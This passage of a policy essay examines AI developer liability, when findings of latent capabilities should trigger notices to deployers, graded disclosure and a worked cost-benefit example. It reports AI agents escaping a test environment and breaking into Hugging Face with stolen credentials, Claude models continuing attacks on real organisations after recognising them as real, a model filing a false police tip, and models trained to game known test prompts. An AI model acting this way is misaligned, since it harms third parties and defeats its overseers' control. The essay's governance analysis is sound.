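Under strict liability, the basic programme costs the developer least, at $60 million including its expected loss, even though the comprehensive one is far better for everybody else. Under negligence, the developer would choose the advanced programme if a court would accept it as reasonable care, because it would then pay only $50 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also encourage the comprehensive programme, but on these figures the developer would still save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

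In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) objects that the Restatement's rule on malfunctions imposes a "perfection tax" on developers. Developers usually write safety goals as outcomes to prevent, such as "do not crash". Under the rule, any failure to prevent the outcome departs from what the developer intended, so the developer is strictly liable however carefully it designed the safeguard. A developer that instructs its model never to open unrelated claims records might then be worse off in court than one that set no such limit.

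### Making ignorance more expensive

Ramakrishnan concludes that changes to liability rules probably can't solve the problem, and that the law should require developers to investigate the risks of their models and give government officials or independent experts the power to check that they have done so. In 2024 Ramakrishnan thought detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but changed position as they began to emerge.

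Compulsory testing means developers can't avoid looking for latent capabilities, but a fixed list of tests would miss tasks nobody had thought of. Developers would also need to investigate reports of surprising behavior after release, and the law would have to require them to tell deployers what they found.

Legislatures could also increase liability for failing to investigate. Under one of Ramakrishnan's proposals, a developer that wrongfully harmed someone would pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. Under another, it would pay extra if it had not hired competent independent investigators. Directors who failed to hire such investigators could be personally liable after a catastrophe.

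Wagner proposed a similar change for chemicals. If a manufacturer had not done minimum safety testing, the court would presume that its product caused the claimant's illness unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. A manufacturer that had tested comprehensively and found little risk would be immune, even if later research proved the product harmful. In *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) argued that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know.

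The presumption would suit AI well. A developer that sold a model for agent work without testing it with a code tool would have to prove that the model did not cause the break-in. The immunity would be a mistake, because a model that passes every test at release may do something dangerous with a newer scaffold, and an immune developer would have little financial reason to keep testing it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a model bill that relies on strict liability. It would cover harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, exempt deployers, and void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to others. Developers of open-weight models would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, which would make releasing the weights a less attractive way to avoid liability,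 although a victim would still have to identify the model. The bill keeps negligence claims, so a developer's test results could still be used against the developer.

A legislature could also protect developers that disclose promptly. A rule like the one for drug injury reports could stop claimants from treating a notice as an admission that the model was defective, while leaving them free to prove the underlying facts. *Catastrophic Liability* suggests a stronger incentive for developers that adopt rigorous safety standards, a liability cap like the one for nuclear operators. But a cap would not limit the damage itself, so victims could go uncompensated. Victims would lose much less if the law protected only the notice.

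### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators can look for things a developer would prefer not to find, but they normally need permission from the developer and help from the developer's staff. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives evaluators a strong reason not to upset the developer. A dispute at OpenAI shows that a developer's own staff may also face difficult choices about what to share.

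In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2 October 2026) covered the dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

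The two sides disagree about why the researchers were fired. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

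Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a disagreement over how staff may work with outside evaluators.

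These accounts don't establish whether the researchers shared something they should have kept private. Neither side attributes the dismissals to a fear of lawsuits, so the case is not evidence that liability made OpenAI more secretive. A developer can have good reasons to control what information leaves the company, since a report on a model's hacking ability might help attackers or expose a customer.

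Still, an employee who fears she could be fired for emailing an evaluator will probably send fewer emails. The three researchers said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. A developer could reduce this risk by agreeing with the evaluator, before an investigation starts, on written rules for what staff may share and who decides in doubtful cases. If the law gave evaluators a right to question staff directly, employees would depend less on their employer's interpretation of those rules.

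## When a finding should trigger a notice and what it should say

A developer that looks for latent capabilities and lets its staff report them still has to decide when a finding is strong enough to send to deployers. If it waits for certainty, the insurer may leave a dangerous tool connected to its chatbot for months, but if it reports every odd test result, the insurer will stop reading its notices.

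### Proof, reasonable evidence or failure to rule it out

Under the strictest rule, a developer would send a notice only after proving that its model could do something dangerous in the real world. Deployers would get few false alarms, but proof can take a long time, and sometimes a developer can't lawfully obtain it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for sharing information about AI abilities that can serve both attackers and defenders, notes that checking a capability can itself be a crime. Confirming that a model had correctly designed a controlled substance, for example, might require making it. A developer also can't lawfully attack a company without its consent to test whether the model can break in, so it might not get proof until a customer has been harmed.

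"Reasonable evidence", the threshold for adding a warning to a drug label, is a lower standard. Under it, a developer must give notice once it has specific results that point to the capability, even without proof, much as under section 10 of the Restatement. But "reasonable" is vague, so a developer that would rather stay silent can always say it needs one more test.

The most cautious rule is to act whenever the developer can't rule a capability out. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its safety policy names certain dangerous capabilities and the protections each one requires. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches this threshold needs AI Safety Level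 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic said in its announcement that a model also needs stronger protections if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below the threshold.

The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic began preparing stronger protections for its next most advanced model. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on these tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. These results didn't establish that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company said it might remove or adjust the protections if later tests showed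 that the model didn't need them.

This was a decision about Anthropic's own safeguards at release, not a notice to deployers, and Anthropic took on much of the burden. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, models that read prompts and answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. The classifiers used some extra computing power and blocked some legitimate requests, but deployers did not have to install or decide anything.

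A notice makes work for deployers, so it should require more than tests failing to rule out a capability. Otherwise, developers would send notices about nearly everything. Anthropic's rule was workable because it covered a few named capabilities with catastrophic consequences, and because the test results had moved towards its threshold.

It therefore makes sense for a developer to use different thresholds of evidence for different actions. It can strengthen its own safeguards and alert a regulator when it can't rule out a catastrophic capability, and write to deployers when it has reasonable evidence of a serious one. It needs proof only to state flatly that the model has the capability.

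*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends adapting a method that US cyber officials use for software flaws. The method leads to a decision such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act" rather than a score, based on factors such as the flaw's technical impact and how easily attackers could automate its use. A developer could track one odd result, attend to a repeated one by testing further, and act on reasonable evidence by sending a notice. People would still have to agree on definitions, since one person might call a capability "high" risk if it could cause 10 deaths and another only if it could cause 1,000.

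A developer that sets its own triggers can also change them. In a later policy document, Anthropic lists its planned protections for each capability threshold beside its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot unconditionally commit to following those recommendations on its own. A deployer that wants a fixed trigger needs it written into its contract.

### The three-part trigger

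Existing rules often require developers to act after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing this language with three measurable triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A change moves benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly alters refusals, or introduces a dangerous ability that was absent before | Evaluate the model again in full |
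| Drift | The model's answers to a large set of prompts shift past a set threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The developer changes something around the model, such as its instructions, filters, tools or computing budget | Disclose the change in a log within a fixed period |

If the developer of the insurer's model doubled the computing time for each answer, it would have to log the change. If the chatbot then started getting the format of claim forms wrong, the developer might also have to update its documentation. If the change tripled the model's score on hacking tasks, the developer would have to test the whole model again.

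The proposal's thresholds are only illustrations, and somebody would have to decide which behaviours matter and how much change is too much. Developers could train models to do well on known test prompts while behaviour elsewhere drifted. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. The triggers suit hosted models best, because deployers may alter open-weight models in ways the developer never sees. Outsiders would need permission to check the results, so the proposal includes legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

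The proposal has a more basic gap for latent capabilities, because all three triggers depend on a change to the deployed system. Read literally, it would require nothing of a developer if an outsider's new scaffold enabled the developer's unchanged model to break into a test network.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses an approach that would close this gap, although for models that developers use inside their own companies. A developer would update its report whenever something invalidated its published safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. A discovery can invalidate a safety case even if the model hasn't changed. Under a similar rule for notices, a developer would write to deployers when a finding contradicts something important that the developer told them.

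This rule depends on developers monitoring themselves, and a developer that has told deployers very little has made few statements that a finding could contradict. Charnock and colleagues therefore add a time limit, with a report due after every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Even a quarterly message that the developer had examined the model and found nothing new would help the insurer, which otherwise can't tell a safe model from an unexamined one.

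### Warning deployers without instructing attackers

A notice to thousands of organisations is effectively public, because an attacker can become a customer or read a leaked copy. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that criminals could intercept safety reports and that even the intended recipients could misuse them. Anthropic has withheld details for this reason. It did not describe the weapons threats it had prioritised in its ASL-3 work, to avoid encouraging attempts, and it published its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) only in redacted form.

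Deployers and attackers mostly need different information, which makes the conflict less severe. The insurer needs to know which version of the model is affected, which tool brings out the capability and what precaution to take. An attacker wants the scaffold's code, the prompts and a record of a successful run, all of which the notice can leave out. Charnock and colleagues make a similar distinction for safety measures. A general account of how a developer trains its model to behave well seldom exposes a weakness, but details of a particular filter or monitoring system might.

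Warning deployers can still help attackers, just by revealing that the model has a capability worth trying. If nobody outside the company knows about the capability and the model is hosted, the developer may do best to spend a few days adding a safeguard before notifying anyone but the regulator. If an outsider has already published the scaffold, attackers can read about it, and silence mainly keeps deployers from protecting themselves. For an open-weight model, delay helps only if it gives software makers time to repair the flaws the model could exploit.

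Leaving out details also makes a notice harder to check, as happened when Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment. The developer should therefore give the full results to at least one outside body.

### Who should hear first

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a system with three roles. Finders, who may be developers, outside evaluators or independent researchers, discover a capability and report it to a coordinator, ideally a US government office. The coordinator sorts the reports and privately passes the important ones to defenders, such as government agencies, AI companies and security teams. This gives defenders as much time as possible to reduce the harm before the information becomes public. The proposal, which drew on interviews with 66 experts, estimates that an office with 15 staff and about $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports.

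In one hypothetical scenario from the proposal, a developer discovers during training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. A government agency confirms the finding, and officials and the developer use the model to find flaws and repair them. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect. The scenario optimistically assumes that infrastructure operators make repairs quickly, but it illustrates how much defenders can gain from a private head start.

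Kolt and colleagues would also give the government the most information. Only officials would learn about training methods, computing resources and planned uses. Evidence of dangerous capabilities would also go to independent experts and to other developers that submit their own reports. A developer could limit especially sensitive findings to particular agencies, or remove its name from the version that competitors see. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether the timing should depend on a fixed number of days or on the level of risk.

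Neither plan gives ordinary deployers a clear place. This is understandable for weapons-related capabilities, which an insurer can do little about. It is a mistake for a capability that appears when a deployer attaches a code tool, because the deployer is then the one who can remove the danger. A version of graded disclosure that includes deployers might look like this:

| Recipient | When | What the developer sends |
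|---|---|---|
| Regulator and a trusted outside evaluator | As soon as the developer suspects a severe capability | Full test conditions, results and safeguards |
| Makers of software the model could attack | At the same time | Details of the flaws they need to repair |
| Affected deployers and their cloud hosts | Within days of reasonable evidence | Versions, conditions and precautions |
| The public | After deployers have had time to act, or at once if the finding leaks | The general capability, the versions and what has changed |

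The regulator comes first because it can compare reports from several developers and warn the operators of essential services, and because a small group can keep details secret more easily than thousands of deployers. But the developer should not have to wait for the regulator's permission before telling deployers. If the precaution is "remove the tool that runs code", the developer can safely tell them the same day. For an open-weight model, the last two rows largely merge, because a public notice may be the only way to reach deployers.

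Developers may resist even private reporting. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a confidential report protects a company's public reputation but that the regulator could still conclude the company's safety practices are inadequate. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal protection for developers that report, and upfront deposits that developers would get back gradually if they took part in good faith.

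A finding about one model may also apply to competitors' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw. The person who finds the flaw has to report it to each company separately. The FLARE-AI system, which the paper introduces, lets that person send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. A researcher whose scaffold brought out a capability in the insurer's model could alert the developers of similar models the same day, and each could decide whether its deployers needed a notice.

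### How long Anthropic took to report incidents

Anthropic's disclosures between July and October 2026 give some idea of how long each stage of reporting can take, though they described incidents in the company's own testing and use rather than notifying deployers of a newly discovered capability.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The earliest incidents were in April. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs. It had found all three incidents by the next day, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its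 account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic sent the notifications four days after starting its review, but took about three months to start that review. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress criticised the delay in detection and asked for a complete timeline.

The people affected by another incident took longer to learn of it. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*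 (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Two days after contacting the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several kinds of unintended action on real websites. Anthropic had already briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This sequence roughly matches graded disclosure, in which a developer informs the authorities and the affected organisations first and then gives the public a less detailed account.

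A developer needs a time limit for reviewing its test records and outside reports, as well as one for sending notices. A deadline that starts when the developer understands a finding would not have shortened the three months before July's review, because nobody had read the relevant logs.

The July account also contained information that deployers could use. In all four runs that affected one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system but continued the attack. Anthropic thought the models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. It added that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the attacks. An insurer using Opus 4.7 as an agent could still have taken the same precaution in a few minutes, but only if someone there had read a long article about test environments.

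### A worked example

Suppose a developer releases a hosted model that solves 3 of 40 cyber tasks in its tests. Five months later, the same model solves 18 of them with a new scaffold. The tasks are simulations, so the developer still doesn't know whether the model could break into a real company's network.

Before this result, the developer put the chance at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9. It now judges that a score of 18 is six times as likely if the model has the real-world capability as if it does not. This factor is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 9, so the new probability is

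6 / (6 + 9) = 0.40,

or 40 per cent. The factor of six is a judgement, and the answer depends heavily on it. With a factor of three, the developer's suspicion would rise only to 25 per cent.

The model has 4,000 deployers, of which 300 let it run code. Checking a product's permissions costs each deployer $2,000. If the capability is real, the expected loss is $4 million, all of it among those 300, and a notice would halve it. Notifying the 300 costs them $600,000 in total. If *p* is the probability that the capability is real, the notice saves an expected *p* × $2 million, so it is worth sending when

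*p* × $2,000,000 > $600,000, or *p* > 0.30.

| Probability that the capability is real | Expected saving | Net benefit of notifying 300 | Net benefit of notifying 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200,000 | −$400,000 | −$7.8 million |
| 30% | $600,000 | $0 | −$7.4 million |
| 40% | $800,000 | $200,000 | −$7.2 million |
| 100% | $2 million | $1.4 million | −$6 million |

The developer should have stayed silent at 10 per cent and should notify the 300 deployers at 40 per cent. Notifying all 4,000 is never worth the cost, because their checks would cost $8 million and the notice could save at most $2 million.

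Sending a notice takes the developer little more work than writing an email, but deployers then have to run the checks. A developer that considered only its own workload and legal risk would be tempted to warn every deployer about every finding, much as drug manufacturers list dozens of side effects on a label.

The result for all 4,000 deployers assumes that every one of them checks its permissions. If the developer instead states in the first line that the notice concerns only products that let the model run code, and each of the 3,700 deployers without such products spends $10 of staff time reading that line, the total cost falls from $8 million to $637,000. The notice is then worth its cost above about 32 per cent. A broad notice is therefore practical when the developer doesn't know which deployers use code tools, as is likely when they buy through a cloud host.

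The size of the possible loss matters even more. If it were $4 billion instead of $4 million, notifying the 300 would be worth the cost at any probability above 0.03 per cent, which in practice means whenever the developer can't rule the capability out. Anthropic's cautious rule for weapons-related capabilities is therefore compatible with a 30 per cent threshold for a more limited danger.

The developer in the example could also test further before deciding whether to send a notice. Suppose two weeks of tests costing $50,000 would show whether the capability is real, and losses would be spread evenly over the next year. Testing first and notifying the 300 only if it is real has an expected net benefit of about $479,000, compared with $200,000 for notifying them now. But if attackers already have the scaffold and half the loss would fall within those two weeks, the benefit of testing first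 drops to $110,000, so the developer should notify them immediately. Real tests rarely settle such a question, so a developer that chooses to wait should set a date to decide with whatever evidence it has by then.

### What the notice should contain

For the same example, the developer might send the following notice. The dates and the details of the test are invented too.

| Field | Draft text |
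|---|---|
| Who is affected | Deployers whose products let the model run code. Others do not need to act. |
| Action | Remove the code tool if the product does not need it. Otherwise, block its access to other systems and require a person to approve each new connection. Allow up to two working days. |
| Version | The 3 June snapshot, including through cloud hosts and any alias that points to it. Tests of smaller models in the same family are under way. |
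| Finding | The model solved 18 of 40 simulated cyber tasks with a new scaffold, compared with 3 at release. The model has not changed. |
| Conditions | A tool that runs code, repeated attempts and several hours of running time, with safeguards off. |
| Confidence | About 40 per cent that the model could break into a real company's network. The evidence comes from one scaffold and one team. |
| Next update | 17 November, or within two days of important new evidence. |

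The notice begins with the affected group and the action they should take, so that most recipients can stop reading after a few seconds and the rest know what to do. The action is a single task because evidence from drug warnings indicates that people are less reliable at following requests to keep watching for a problem.

The version field should contain more than the model's name. Longpre and colleagues found that to fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, but that most reporting systems collect only the name or leave the rest to an open-ended answer. Deployers need the same kind of detail from developers. FLARE-AI produces machine-readable reports, and a notice in a similar format would let the insurer's systems check automatically whether its chatbot uses an affected version.

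A figure of 40 per cent may look more precise than it is, so the notice also states how limited the evidence is. The number is still better than "may" or "could", which one reader might take to mean 5 per cent and another 80. The notice needs to distinguish completing simulated cyber tasks from breaking into a real company's network. The developer has observed only the first, and a deployer that confused the two might abandon a useful product.

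The regulator should get a longer version. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes that a report to the coordinator include all the dangerous-capability tests run on the model, current and planned safeguards, and the computing power used in training. The report would omit the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which thieves could use to build a competing system. Deployers don't need those details either. The proposal also includes a label showing how sensitive the report is. Notices to deployers need a similar label so that the insurer knows whether it may forward its notice to the company that makes its claims software.

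Giving a date for the next update commits the developer to following up. If further tests reduce its suspicion to 5 per cent, it should withdraw the notice and explain why, much as Anthropic kept the option to remove the ASL-3 protections. Otherwise the insurer may keep paying a clerk to approve connections long after the reason has disappeared, and may be less willing to act on the next notice.
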